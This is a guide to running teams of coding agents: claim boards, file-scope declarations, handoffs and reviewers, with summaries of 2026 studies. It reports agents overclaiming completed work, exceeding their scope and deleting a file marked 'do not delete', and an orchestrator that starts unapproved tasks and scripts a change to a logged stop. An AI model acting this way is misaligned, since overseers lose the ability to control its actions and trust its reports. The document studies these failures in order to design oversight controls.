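The board should reject any dependency that completes a circle. If task 212 depends on 214, and 214 depends on a third task that depends on 212, none of the three will ever become ready. A script can also miss tasks that are ready, because the Beads command that lists them shows at most 100 by default, according to Gas City's glossary. A script that needs all of them has to lift the limit.

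Beads can make a task the child of a larger one, but its documentation is inconsistent about whether blocking the parent also blocks the child. According to the core concepts page, it does, while *Issues & Dependencies* lists parent-child links as having no effect on readiness. Before relying on these links, Marta can test her version by creating a parent task and a child task, blocking the parent, and checking whether the child is still listed as ready.

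### How existing boards settle claims

Work boards range from text files to hosted issue trackers. Beads is a database with a command for claiming tasks. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, Claude Code's agent teams keep a task list in files on one machine. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini used text files in a Git repository. Many companies already have Jira or Linear, which are hosted issue trackers for people, and can let their agents read and update tickets there.

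| Board | Where the records are | How one of two claimants wins |
|---|---|---|
| Beads | A database in each copy of the project, or on a shared server | The first claim command succeeds |
| Agent teams | Files on one machine | A file lock admits one claimant at a time |
| C compiler | Text files in a shared Git repository | Git rejects the second push |
| Jira or Linear | The vendor's server | The team has to arrange this itself |

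In Beads, one command can find the first ready task and claim it, but the claim is guaranteed only within a single database. By default, each copy of the project has its own database, which accepts one writer at a time. Copies exchange changes by pushing and pulling, as Beads' *Sync Concepts* describes. If Marta's and Owen's agents work on different laptops, both sides could successfully claim task 212 and discover the conflict only when they synchronise. Beads therefore advises against simultaneous changes from several copies without the database server. Server mode is the right choice for a team because it allows many writers.

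Each agent that can run at the same time needs a different name. The owner in Beads is plain text, and an agent can repeat a claim it already holds without getting an error. This is useful when a session crashes and its replacement resumes the task under the same name. But if all of Marta's agents are called "marta", a second agent's claim on 212 would probably pass as a repeat of the first, and both agents would start work.

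Anthropic's agent teams, which are experimental and off by default, need less setup. A lead session creates the tasks, and its teammates either receive assignments or take the next free task. Completing a task automatically unblocks those that depend on it. A team can have a script run when an agent tries to mark a task complete, and the task stays incomplete if the script exits with code 2. Marta could use the script to run the tests, so that an agent couldn't mark task 212 complete if they failed.

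In Claude Code's agent teams, a teammate in planning mode sends its plan to the lead for approval. Claude Code approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead examining it, so approval does not show that anyone reviewed the plan.

### Lock files in the C compiler experiment

Carlini had 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a C compiler in Rust. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel, at a cost of just under $20,000. With no orchestrator, each agent chose its next task and claimed it by adding a file, such as parse_if_statement.txt, to a shared folder.

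The claim works because Git accepts a push only from someone who has the latest version. If two agents add the same file, the first push succeeds and Git rejects the second. The second agent then has to fetch the latest version, finds the file there and picks another task. The files should differ in content, such as by including the agent's name, because Git would otherwise combine two identical files without reporting a conflict. In a UT Austin lecture about the experiment, the file contains the agent's name. In the course's own exercises, agents claim tasks by creating directories, which fails if the directory already exists. The course notes that any atomic claim works if the agents' files are kept apart.

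Carlini describes no expiry for the lock files. One agent accidentally killed its own process, and if an agent did that while holding a lock, the leftover file would block the task until somebody deleted it. Because agents named their own tasks, two of them could also claim the same bug under different file names.

The larger difficulty was dividing the work. Claims can keep agents apart only if someone has first split the work into tasks that are actually separate. While the agents were fixing hundreds of separate failing tests, each could take a different one. But building the Linux kernel was a single large task, and all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini worked around this with a new test program that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler, so different agents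 encountered different bugs.

### Using Jira or Linear as the board

The existing tracker has advantages for Marta's shop. Customers' bug reports already arrive there, people know how to read it, and a central server can assign simple task numbers without collisions. The description can hold the acceptance criteria, and the team can add states for review. Beads' documentation describes Jira and GitHub Issues as not designed for AI agents, but Beads is a competing product.

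Claims are the weak point of a Jira board, because two agents can both see a ticket as unassigned and enter themselves as assignee unless the update is conditional on an unchanged record. The easiest precaution is to let only the orchestrator assign tickets, one at a time. If agents choose their own tickets, the team can keep claims, leases and fencing numbers in a small database and copy the owner and state to Jira for people to see. If the two records disagree about a claim, the database should take precedence.

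### Gas Town: lasting names, short sessions and the cost of supervision

Steve Yegge's Gas Town uses Beads to organise agents into roles. A person talks to a coordinating agent called the Mayor, which gives tasks to workers called polecats. A polecat's session ends with its task, but its name and work history remain, so a new session can look up what earlier ones did and the board can show a worker's record over many sessions. Finished work goes to a separate merge process, so polecats never push to main. According to the project, coordination usually becomes chaotic at 4 to 10 agents, and Gas Town lets a team grow to 20 or 30, but the project offers no experiment to support those figures.

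*Thoughts on Welcome to Gas Town*, a sympathetic blog post about the system, raises three concerns. First, both the workers and their supervisors seem to depend on Dolt, the database under Beads, though the author is not entirely sure of this. If Dolt stops, nobody can create tasks and all work halts. Second, Gas Town leaves nearly every decision to a language model, so supervision also uses tokens, and the number of supervising agents seems to grow with the number of workers. Third, Gas Town is designed to keep agents moving, which is little help when an agent is confidently doing the wrong thing.

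The first concern applies to any board with one authoritative record. Halting is arguably safer than letting each agent carry on with its own copy, because several could then claim the same ticket. However, Beads appears to let tickets be reclaimed after 15 minutes by default, so the first clean-up after a 20-minute outage could take tickets from every agent, including those still working. Marta should give the agents a few minutes to renew their claims before she turns the clean-up back on.

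Yegge has been open about the cost, as the post acknowledges, and has warned people against using the system before they are ready. The post suggests cheaper local models for simple supervision. Gas Town's version 1.0.0, from April 2026, lets users choose a different model for each agent and limit how many polecats run at once. Its lowest level of monitoring is an ordinary program that checks in every three minutes and uses no tokens, but the three levels of agents above it still use them. For five implementers, a scheduled script that reclaims expired leases handles the most common failure at almost no cost.

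The third concern is harder to address from the board, because claims and leases ensure that a single agent is working on ticket 212 but not that its fix is correct.

### Declaring which files a task will change

Two agents with different tickets can still edit the same code. The "files in scope" field helps the orchestrator avoid this, but it is only a prediction unless a program enforces it. Nikolaev's Claim Plane enforces the scope by requiring each agent to declare its intended edits before starting.

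A declaration names the exact commit that the agent starts from, the edits it expects to make (committed edits), and the edits it might need (contingent edits). Only committed edits reserve code immediately. For ticket 212, impl-1 might declare a committed edit to the expiry function in discounts.py and a contingent edit to the time-zone function in dates.py. Claim Plane compares this declaration with those of all active agents, then allows the work, makes one agent wait for another, or requires a new plan.

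The agent then edits files through a program that checks each change:

1. An edit to the expiry function goes through, because impl-1 has reserved it.
2. An edit to the time-zone function triggers a new comparison. If no other agent has reserved that code, the program reserves it for impl-1 and makes the edit.
3. An edit to checkout.py fails, because impl-1 never declared it.

The check works only if the agent has no other way to write to the files. The current version also stores its leases on a single machine.

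Nikolaev's second *Claim Plane* paper (2026) tests the system on 30 pairs of features from CooperBench, the benchmark on which pairs of agents did badly. Half of the pairs were known to conflict. Nikolaev ran each pair three times under each of four arrangements, for 360 runs. The strict version of the system treats every declared edit as committed, while the flexible version distinguishes committed from contingent edits. A run passes if both features work after the changes are combined.

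| Arrangement | Runs that passed | Runs in which the agents took turns | Estimated time | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, no declarations | 23.3% | 0% | 134 seconds | $0.028 |
| Strict declarations | 50.0% | 96.7% | 188 seconds | $0.092 |
| Flexible declarations | 22.2% | 40.0% | 172 seconds | $0.085 |
| Always taking turns | 50.0% | 100% | 181 seconds | $0.025 |

Strict declarations more than doubled the success rate compared with unrestricted parallel work. The rate rose from 6.7% to 60.0% on the conflicting pairs and stayed at 40.0% on the others. But the system achieved this by making the agents take turns in 87 of 90 runs, including 42 of the 45 without a known conflict. Simply telling the agents to take turns worked equally well, was slightly faster and cost about a quarter as much, since it needed no planning model.

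Flexible declarations distinguished the pairs better, making agents take turns in two thirds of the conflicting runs and 13.3% of the others. But 46 of the 90 runs later stopped because an agent attempted an undeclared edit. In 45 of those 46, the agent had declared the right file but the wrong part of it, and 15 of the attempted edits were within ten lines of a declared section. The program could not let the agent amend its declaration and continue.

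Nikolaev's experiment is better evidence of how declarations fail than of how much they help. He was evaluating his own system, with one coding model and only seven underlying tasks from three Python projects. The 95% interval for the gain from strict declarations runs from 9.6 to 60.0 percentage points. The agents also received hints about where to make their changes, and the times are estimates because the model calls ran one after another.

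For Marta, whole files are a more practical unit than line ranges. They would have avoided nearly all of the blocked edits, though with more waiting. She can also start without a program that intercepts every edit. When an implementer submits a pull request, the board can compare the changed files with the files in scope. If the pull request for 212 also changes checkout.py, the board holds it until the orchestrator has checked that no active ticket covers that file and added the file to the record. The agent has already done the work by then, so the check doesn't save any tokens, but it still happens before the change reaches main.

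## Handing a task from one agent to another

A handoff is the written record that passes a task from one agent or session to the next. When ticket 212 goes to review, the board shows who worked on it and which revision to examine, but not which fixes the implementer tried and abandoned, or what it left undone. Unless the handoff includes that information, it is lost when the implementer's session ends, and the next agent has to rediscover it or work without it.

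### How much a written handoff helps

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured the effort an agent spends rediscovering what the previous agent had already learned. They interrupted an agent on 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified at up to three points: after its first edit, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. This gave them 181 repositories containing partial work. A second agent then continued from each one with either the files alone or the files plus the full log of the first session, a free-form summary, or notes with fixed fields.

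The table gives the median number of events (model actions and tool outputs) the second agent needed and the share of tasks it solved.

| What the second agent received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 events, 46.4% | 49 events, 42.5% | 175 events, 34.3% |
| Full log | 41 events, 52.5% | 21 events, 49.2% | 73 events, 49.2% |
| Summary | 53 events, 51.4% | 33 events, 44.2% | 123 events, 43.6% |
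| Structured notes | 55 events, 50.8% | 39 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

Every kind of handoff saved work for all three models, although the counts don't include the work of writing the notes. Summaries and structured notes clearly helped Devstral solve more tasks, but the gains of 1.1 to 5.0 points for the other two models could be due to chance. All three models are fairly small, with 24 to 31 billion parameters.

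The full log worked best, but it made the second agent's first prompt about 87,000 characters long, compared with about 10,000 for either the structured notes or the summary. Notes failed when they lost an important detail. In one task, the structured notes left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the second agent failed. It solved the same task when given either the log or the summary.

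A log can also mislead the agent that receives it. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models in the middle of tasks and kept the edited files each time. When Claude Haiku 4.5 handed over to the stronger Opus 4.7, Opus closed 47% of the gap between the two models' success rates with Haiku's full log, and 64% with no log. For a pair of GPT-5.6 models, the figures were 36% and 84%. When the stronger model handed over to the weaker one, the weaker model did better with the log than without it.

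If a cheap model gets stuck on ticket 212, Marta should therefore be wary of passing its whole log to a stronger one. She could also have the stronger model start from scratch. For the Claude pair, restarting with Opus cost $0.90 per task, including Haiku's discarded attempt, while continuing from Haiku's full log cost $1.61 and solved fewer tasks.

### What to write down

An agent that knows nothing about the earlier session needs six things:

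- the goal, in the words of the acceptance criteria on the board
- the files it may change
- the decisions so far, including rejected options, so that it doesn't try them again
- the exact revision that the handoff describes
- the commands that the previous agent ran, with their results
- whatever remains open, and who should deal with it.

The first two items should be exact copies, because summaries lose constraints. Coding agents summarise their own context when it fills up. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints that users had given in 44 real coding sessions and found that the next automatic summary dropped 19% of them. An agent can often recover a lost product requirement from the code, but not a rule about its own behaviour, such as "ask before changing checkout.py", because the code doesn't record it.

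*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a harsher test in which summaries kept only 17% of constraints on average. Extracting the constraints separately and pinning them preserved most of them.

Each decision also needs the name of whoever made it. Otherwise an implementer's guess that all dates should use London time could be mistaken for Marta's rule in the third session. The same review describes tests of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, a stored note kept a claim but lost the restrictions on its use. Storing the source's authority with each note eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

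### A sample handoff from implementer to reviewer

Agents often claim to have done more than they did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of test runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a report that claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files.

Agents often do run the tests they report. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps examined. But an agent may conclude more from a passing test than the test supports. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), one agent reported that a plugin should start normally, though it had tested the plugin only with a mock client in place of the real services.

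A useful handoff separates claims that rest only on the implementer's word from evidence that the reviewer can check in a record the implementer doesn't control. Here is a handoff for ticket 212, which impl-3 has just finished.

| Line | Content | Kind | How the reviewer can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | shop-212, from impl-3 | Evidence | Look up the owner on the board |
| Goal | A code that ends on 30 June stops working at midnight London time; tests cover a summer date and a winter date | Evidence | Read the criteria on the board, which impl-3 cannot edit |
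| Permitted files | discounts.py, test_discounts.py | Evidence | Read the list on the board |
| Revision | 4c1e on branch 212-claim-2, starting from 70ab on main | Evidence | Compare with the head revision of the pull request |
| Changed files | discounts.py, test_discounts.py | Evidence | Have Git compare 70ab with 4c1e |
| Command and result | `pytest` at 4c1e: 340 tests passed | Evidence | Open the continuous integration log or rerun the command |
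| Test of the fix | The new test fails on the old code | Claim | Run the new test with discounts.py from 70ab |
| Decision taken | Convert the current time to London time before comparing dates; impl-3's own choice | Claim | Read the changed lines and judge the choice |
| Option rejected | Add an hour to the server's time; codes would then end an hour early in winter | Claim | Work through a January date |
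| Result | Both acceptance criteria are met | Claim | Compare the tests with the criteria |
| Still open | Discount emails may show the wrong end time; Marta to decide whether this needs a ticket | Claim | Search the email code for end times |

The reviewer first checks the evidence and confirms that the changed files are on the permitted list and that the tests passed on the right revision. It then opens the new test and finds a July date but no winter date. The claim that both criteria are met is false, even though all 340 tests passed. The reviewer replies with a request for the missing test, naming the criterion and revision 4c1e.

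When impl-3 adds the January test in 9b7d, the lines about the revision, the changed files and the test result become out of date. A program should update them, because an implementer that copies its old handoff could easily leave in the earlier result. KC and Budathoki divided their structured notes in much the same way. A program filled in the changed files and the last test result from logs, and the model wrote about its understanding, its doubts and the next step. They also told the second agent to treat the notes as history to verify.

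Marta can test her handoff format by giving a handoff to a new session with no other context, as the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends. She asks the session what is done and what evidence shows it, which decision is blocking the work, and what to check next. If she has to help it answer, the handoff is missing information.

### Whether a written limit keeps an agent in scope

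The sample names two permitted files, but nothing in it prevents impl-3 from editing a third. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a written limit helps. They gave Claude Code 76 harmless tasks, each in two versions that were identical except that one prompt ended by stating what the agent was allowed to do. One task was to tidy a folder that held some temporary files and the only copy of the production passwords. They logged commands and compared the files before and after. A run counted as out of scope if the agent made an unauthorized change or read sensitive files without permission.

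Removing the statement raised the share of such runs from 0.0% to 17.1% (13 of 76) with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These figures probably exaggerate the usual effect. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 tasks by hand and describe the result as an upper bound. They also ran 500 scenarios with randomly varied wording, files and other features. In those scenarios, GLM-4.6 went out of scope in 14.4% of runs without a statement and 11.8% with an explicit one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. MiniMax's rate on the 76 tasks without the statement also varied, from 21.1% in one set of runs to 6.6% in another. The agents ran with permission prompts switched off, so nobody could refuse an action.

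Every handoff should state the task's scope, since this takes only one line and may help a good deal. An agent can still exceed the stated scope. In one of the runs with an explicit limit, an agent deleted a folder containing a file marked "do not delete".

### Three kinds of enforcement

Hartman (2026), in *Introducing Consort*, distinguishes three ways of getting an agent to follow a rule:

- **Instructions the agent may ignore.** The prompt tells impl-3 to change only two files.
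- **Strong specifications given in advance.** People settle the requirements and the plan in detail, then trust the agent to build what they describe.
- **Controls the agent cannot edit.** A program outside the agent's reach compares the changed files with the list and rejects the change if they differ.

Consort, Hartman's own system for running coding agents, relies mainly on the third kind. An ordinary program decides which agent works next, so no language model can skip a step. The program locks the approved tests during each unit of work, detects changes to the specification, and records success only when the code passes in a test runner against a copy of a real database. The agents share no memory and exchange everything through files, so the program can restart any of them from those files.

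The distinction helps in judging what a rule can guarantee. It doesn't show that stricter enforcement produces better code, which Hartman presents as a hypothesis for a later experiment.

### A workflow that relied on instructions

Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied what happens when almost every control is an instruction. They designed a workflow for Claude Code and used it for nine features in seven projects, including a Fortran solver, Python programs, two books and the paper itself. Nearly all the model responses in the surviving transcripts came from Claude Opus 5. Work passes through six stages, and the user must approve each document before the next stage begins:

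1. PDR, or product decision record, states one decision and the alternatives that the user discarded.
2. SPEC sets out the requirements, with a source for every technical claim.
3. PLAN lists the files to change and the steps, each with a way to verify it.
4. TASKS divides the plan into small tasks that an agent can do without any other information.
5. EXECUTE carries out the tasks.
6. ARCHIVE stores the documents and proposes lessons for the project's memory.

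During EXECUTE, an orchestrator gives each task to a new implementer, which Abdo and Brom call an executor. The executor receives only the task, with its list of permitted files, and a fixed paragraph that limits it to those files. If it notices another problem, it should record the problem without fixing it.

The orchestrator checks for undeclared changes after each block of tasks. It lists the path, size and modification time of every file in the project's output folder and compares this list with one from the start of the round. If a file has changed and no completed task declared it, the orchestrator must stop. It runs this check itself and records its own verdict.

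The agents finished 288 of the 581 planned tasks. Nearly all of the unfinished tasks were in two book revisions, where the agents finished 63 of 354. They finished 225 of 227 in the other seven features.

The orchestrator flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 block checks, and the check stopped the work in four cases.

| Where the undeclared change came from | Flagged checks | Stops |
|---|---|---|
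| A cloud-storage program that synchronised the folder | 6 | 3 |
| The orchestrator, working outside any task, mostly at the authors' request | 3 | 0 |
| A test command that rebuilt files missing from the task's list | 1 | 0 |
| An executor that ran a syntax check on its own initiative | 1 | 1 |

The executors left only one undeclared change in the folder, although they broke other rules, for example by refactoring code nobody had asked them to touch. The orchestrator was less reliable. It continued past flagged changes, and it recorded some undeclared changes as clean, so 11 is a minimum. At least three times, it also made a new starting list that already included changes from outside the tasks.

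In the worst case, the orchestrator asked whether to replace the figures in a book chapter, took an ambiguous answer as consent and added four tasks. The reviewer objected that nobody had approved the tasks, but the orchestrator edited them and started them within two minutes, without asking the authors. The authors later ordered it to undo the replacement.

The block check then flagged the reversal, and the orchestrator logged a stop. Seconds later, the orchestrator ran a script to change that verdict to "yes, continued". The stop remained in the log only because the script targeted the wrong row. Four minutes later, the orchestrator had checked the next block in the same round without receiving a message from the authors.

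Some handoffs worked well, as in a book revision that ran in eight rounds over fifteen days, where each round resumed from the task checkboxes and logs. But in four tasks of one round, an executor noted that the text never referred to two of the figures. The orchestrator copied each note into the log, and nobody acted on them until the authors noticed the problem. This is why the "still open" line in the sample names Marta.

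The workflow also has a read-only reviewer that checks each document against a fixed list of defects for that document's stage. Its 111 surviving reports cover 20 documents and contain 75 blocking findings, which are problems the orchestrator must fix before it delivers the document. The first review found at least one blocking problem in 15 of the 20 documents. Common examples were technical claims without a source, subjective acceptance criteria and verification steps that an agent could not run as written.

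Nobody checked how many of the findings were real defects or how many defects the reviewer missed. Only six of the reports concern the EXECUTE stage, so the results provide little evidence about code review. They do suggest that a specification is worth reviewing before any implementer receives it.

The reviewer was supposed to receive only the document's location and stage. But 39 of the 81 surviving prompts also included the orchestrator's account of the work, such as summaries of earlier findings and claims that it had fixed them. A reviewer that reads such a claim may check that part less carefully, and the main reason to review in a fresh session is to keep the reviewer independent of the author's account.

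Abdo and Brom had no control condition, so they cannot tell whether the scope paragraph or the block check prevented anything. They also designed the workflow and were its only users. Claude Code, the system under study, analyzed its own logs, and no second person coded the cases. The individual failures are still informative, because one attempt to rewrite a stop shows that the orchestrator could attempt it.

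### Which handoff rules a program can enforce

Marta can move most of the rules in the sample handoff out of the agents' reach.

| Rule | Control outside the agent |
|---|---|
| The goal stays as Marta wrote it | The board rejects the implementer's edits to the criteria |
| The implementer changes only permitted files | A program compares the files changed in Git with the board's list |
| The handoff describes the latest revision | A program reads the revision from Git and withdraws the handoff after a new commit |
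| The test results are real | Continuous integration runs the tests and records the result |
| Old tests stay in force | Continuous integration also runs the tests from main against the new code |
| A failed check stops the work | The program that starts agents waits until a person clears the failure |
| New tasks need approval | The board keeps a new task closed until Marta approves it |
| The reviewer doesn't see the orchestrator's narrative | A program writes the reviewer's prompt from the task and the revision |

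Abdo and Brom suggest several similar changes but have not tested them. They do cite a study by Dhruv and colleagues in which agents that had only a written limit on repetitions exceeded it. One reached 67 repetitions when its limit was 30.

A stricter check must raise fewer false alarms, or people will learn to clear every failure without looking. More than half of the flagged changes in the gated workflow came from the cloud-storage program. Marta's check would avoid most of these, since Git compares the contents of committed files and ignores their modification times. If she decides during the work that impl-3 may edit another file, she should add it to the board's list first, so that the check doesn't flag the change.

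A program can require the implementer to fill in the "option rejected" and "still open" lines, but it can't check whether the reasoning is sound or whether the implementer has left out a problem, so those lines remain claims.

The controls also have to be stored where the agents cannot edit them. Teams often keep their continuous integration settings in the same repository as the code, so an implementer could weaken the file check in the same commit as the fix. While the agents use Marta's login, they could also rewrite the criteria on the board and clear a failed check in her name.

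## Setting up the reviewing agent

When impl-3 submits revision 4c1e of ticket 212, a program starts a reviewing agent. Before that, Marta has to choose what context the reviewer gets, which model it uses, which commands it may run and what question it answers. She also has to decide how many reviewers to use and who fixes the defects they find. There is little evidence on most of these choices, and some common advice is based on a single experiment or a vendor's claim.

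### The implementer's session or a new one

The simplest option is to ask the implementer to check its own work in the same session. Its context still holds the abandoned attempts and the reasons for every decision, which could hurt the review. Early statements in a context tend to shape a model's later answers, so a model that has just justified a date comparison in its code may justify it again. Models also tend to become less accurate as their context gets longer.

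In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether a model reviews better in a new session. Abdo and Brom cite this experiment as a reason for giving their reviewer its own session. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten Python modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and Song had five errors planted in each. The same model reviewed every item three times under each of four conditions, for 360 reviews. A program matched the findings to the planted errors.

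In the table, precision is the share of findings that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are. The p-values compare each condition's F1 with that of the first row. By the usual convention, a p-value below 0.05 means the difference is unlikely to be chance.

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
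| New session, finished work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | – |
| Same session, first review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 0.26 |
| New session, finished work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 0.057 |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 0.004 |

The new session clearly beat a second review in the old session. It did not clearly beat a new session that also had the original request, or a single review in the old session, which found slightly more of the errors but raised more false alarms.

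Song's first version of the paper claimed that the new session beat all three alternatives. The revised version leaves out one run of the first same-session review because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, and Song could not confirm that they were the model's own output. All three differences are significant only if that run is included, so the broader claim depends on data that Song no longer trusts. The new session also ranked first in only one of the three runs. The work was in Korean, but the new sessions mostly reviewed it in English, which may have helped the model or made its findings harder for the program to match.

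Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that Cognition's reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each pull request written by the company's coding agent, Devin. About 58% of these bugs are severe, such as logic errors, missing edge cases and security holes. Yan reports that the arrangement works best when the two agents share no context beforehand. The reviewer then has a much shorter context, and without the implementer's instructions it has to work backwards from the code, so it can question something the implementer accepted, including an insecure request from the user.

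Yan does not say who confirmed the bugs, how many findings were false alarms, or how the agents performed with a shared context. The figures suggest that a second session of the same model can find bugs the first one left behind, but they don't show how much of that is due to the clean context.

A new session is still the sensible default because it uses few tokens and gives the review its own record. Song estimates that a review takes about 5,000 tokens, while the session that produced the work typically takes more than 50,000. But a new session does not guarantee a clean context. The orchestrator's account of the work can leak into the reviewer's prompt, as it did in Abdo and Brom's workflow, and some programs load saved notes automatically.

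*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of the second problem. During one run, Claude Code saved a note that made later runs skip a whole folder. The skipping stopped once the researchers deleted the saved notes. Marta should therefore turn off saved memory for the reviewer, or at least keep a copy of what the reviewer loads.

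She should still give the reviewer the acceptance criteria. Yan's reviewer works without the specification, but the missing winter test in 4c1e is a defect only because the ticket requires one. The reviewer needs the task and the revision, but not the implementer's reasons for believing the revision satisfies it.

### The same model or a different one

A reviewer that uses the same model as the implementer might judge code too leniently when it resembles its own (self-preference). It might also have the same gaps in its knowledge and so make the same mistakes (correlated errors).

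Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for mixing this legitimate preference with bias. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested self-preference on code, using other models as a comparison. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, also chose Claude's solution about 64% of the time. Much of the remaining gap came from a preference for documentation. When only one solution had a docstring, a short description at the top of a function, Claude picked that solution 84% of the time. No model showed a significant preference for its own code once the researchers had normalised the style.

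The bias persists in some models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text, and all of them favoured their own output to some degree. Many also favoured output from models in the same family. However, a code reviewer has a different job, which is to find faults in one change rather than choose the better of two.

Correlated errors are the more serious concern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both answered wrongly. If the models picked at random among three wrong options, their answers would match a third of the time. According to Song, the models on one leaderboard matched about 60% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

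Studies in other fields also found that models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three developers, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But the overlap varies widely between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) shows four pairs whose rates of shared wrong answers range from 0.021 to 0.465. Choosing a second model from another company may therefore help a lot or hardly at all.

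These studies measure wrong answers, but a reviewer usually fails by missing something. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested that directly by giving the same 30 items to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 32.3%, compared with 28.6% for Opus in a new session, but the difference could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%, or 27.0% without the original request, so using a different but weaker model gave no advantage.

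The results varied with the kind of work. Opus scored highest on code, at 40.7% to GPT-5.4's 37.2%, while GPT-5.4 led on the tutorials by 42.1% to 24.5%. Song did not test these differences for significance. Models from other developers also raised a distinctive kind of false alarm, reporting that features or tools did not exist when they were apparently missing from the reviewer's training data. By a rough keyword count, these gaps in training data caused 9.4% of their false alarms.

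If Marta pays for only one reviewer, it should be the strongest model she can afford, whoever made it. If she adds a second reviewer, a different model becomes more attractive.

### What a second reviewer adds when blind spots overlap

Suppose implementers submit 200 defective changes and a reviewer catches 60% of them, missing 80. If a second reviewer also catches 60% and its misses are independent of the first one's, it catches 48 of those 80 and leaves 32.

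Now suppose neither reviewer can detect 40 of the 200 defects, perhaps because both models are wrong about how the same library works. Each reviewer still catches 120 defects, but all from the 160 that are detectable. The first reviewer misses a quarter of the detectable defects, or 40, and the second misses a quarter of those, or 10. With the 40 that neither can detect, 50 defects remain.

In general, with D defective changes, a catch rate of c and B defects that no reviewer can see, each reviewer misses a share m of the visible defects:

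m = 1 − cD / (D − B)

If the reviewers' misses are otherwise independent, k reviewers leave B + (D − B)mᵏ defects.

| Defects invisible to every reviewer | Left by one reviewer | Left by two | Left by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 32 | 12.8 |
| 20 | 80 | 40 | 26.7 |
| 40 | 80 | 50 | 42.5 |
| 60 | 80 | 62.9 | 60.4 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The first column of results is the same in every row, so a team that knows only how well each reviewer does alone cannot tell which row applies. With 40 invisible defects, a third reviewer catches only 7.5 more. Marta would probably do better to spend the money for a third reviewer on a different kind of check, such as a test against real orders.

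Song's second experiment is a real parallel. In the first run, Opus in a new session found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85 and missed 65. Independent reviewers with the same catch rates would have missed about 54. Under the formula's assumptions, an overlap of 35 implies that neither model could detect about 48 of the errors. In practice, errors probably range from easy to hard to detect, and the models may have found some of the 65 without the matching program recognising it.

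The mixed pair still did better, finding 56.7% of the errors, than two reviews by Opus, which together found 64 errors (42.7%). That difference is significant, but it doesn't prove that variety helped, because GPT-5.4 may simply be the stronger reviewer. On the 29 items for which Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Song made these comparisons after the fact, and the mixed pair in the headline result was one of the better combinations of runs.

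Marta should keep every finding from both reviews and have someone check each one. Of the 85 errors found, 50 appeared in only one of the two reviews, so keeping only the findings that both shared would have discarded most of the errors. Checking takes time, since an average Opus review in a new session contained 4.5 findings, of which 3.1 matched no planted error. Some of those may have been real defects that Song hadn't planted.

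One strong reviewer is probably enough for most tickets. A second reviewer from another developer is worth trying on code that handles prices, payments or passwords.

### Reading the change or running it

A read-only reviewer can open files but can't run commands. This prevents it from doing damage, but also from checking whether the new test fails on the old code. That test result would give it outside feedback. In work that Song cites, Huang and colleagues found that models asked to correct their reasoning without such feedback could become less accurate.

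Dhruv and colleagues built such feedback into a project that translates MCFM, a particle physics program, from Fortran to C++. Each translated file must pass two checks. A script first changes the file on purpose and confirms that the benchmark result changes too. It then confirms that the unaltered file gives the same numbers as the original Fortran, within a fixed tolerance. The first check is needed because a benchmark that never used the file would pass the second whatever the file contained.

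A person or agent has to read the code as well as run it, because benchmarks can miss some errors. One of the Fortran files defined four levels of numerical precision. Some runs translated them as actual C++ numeric types and others as integer values, which can't be used as types. Both versions passed every benchmark because none of the translated code used the definitions yet.

For ticket 212, the reviewer could run three checks in a throwaway copy of the repository at commit 4c1e. The server is on Greenwich Mean Time.

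| What the reviewer runs | Result if the fix is right |
|---|---|
| The new test, with discounts.py from the old revision 70ab | The test fails, because the old code has the bug |
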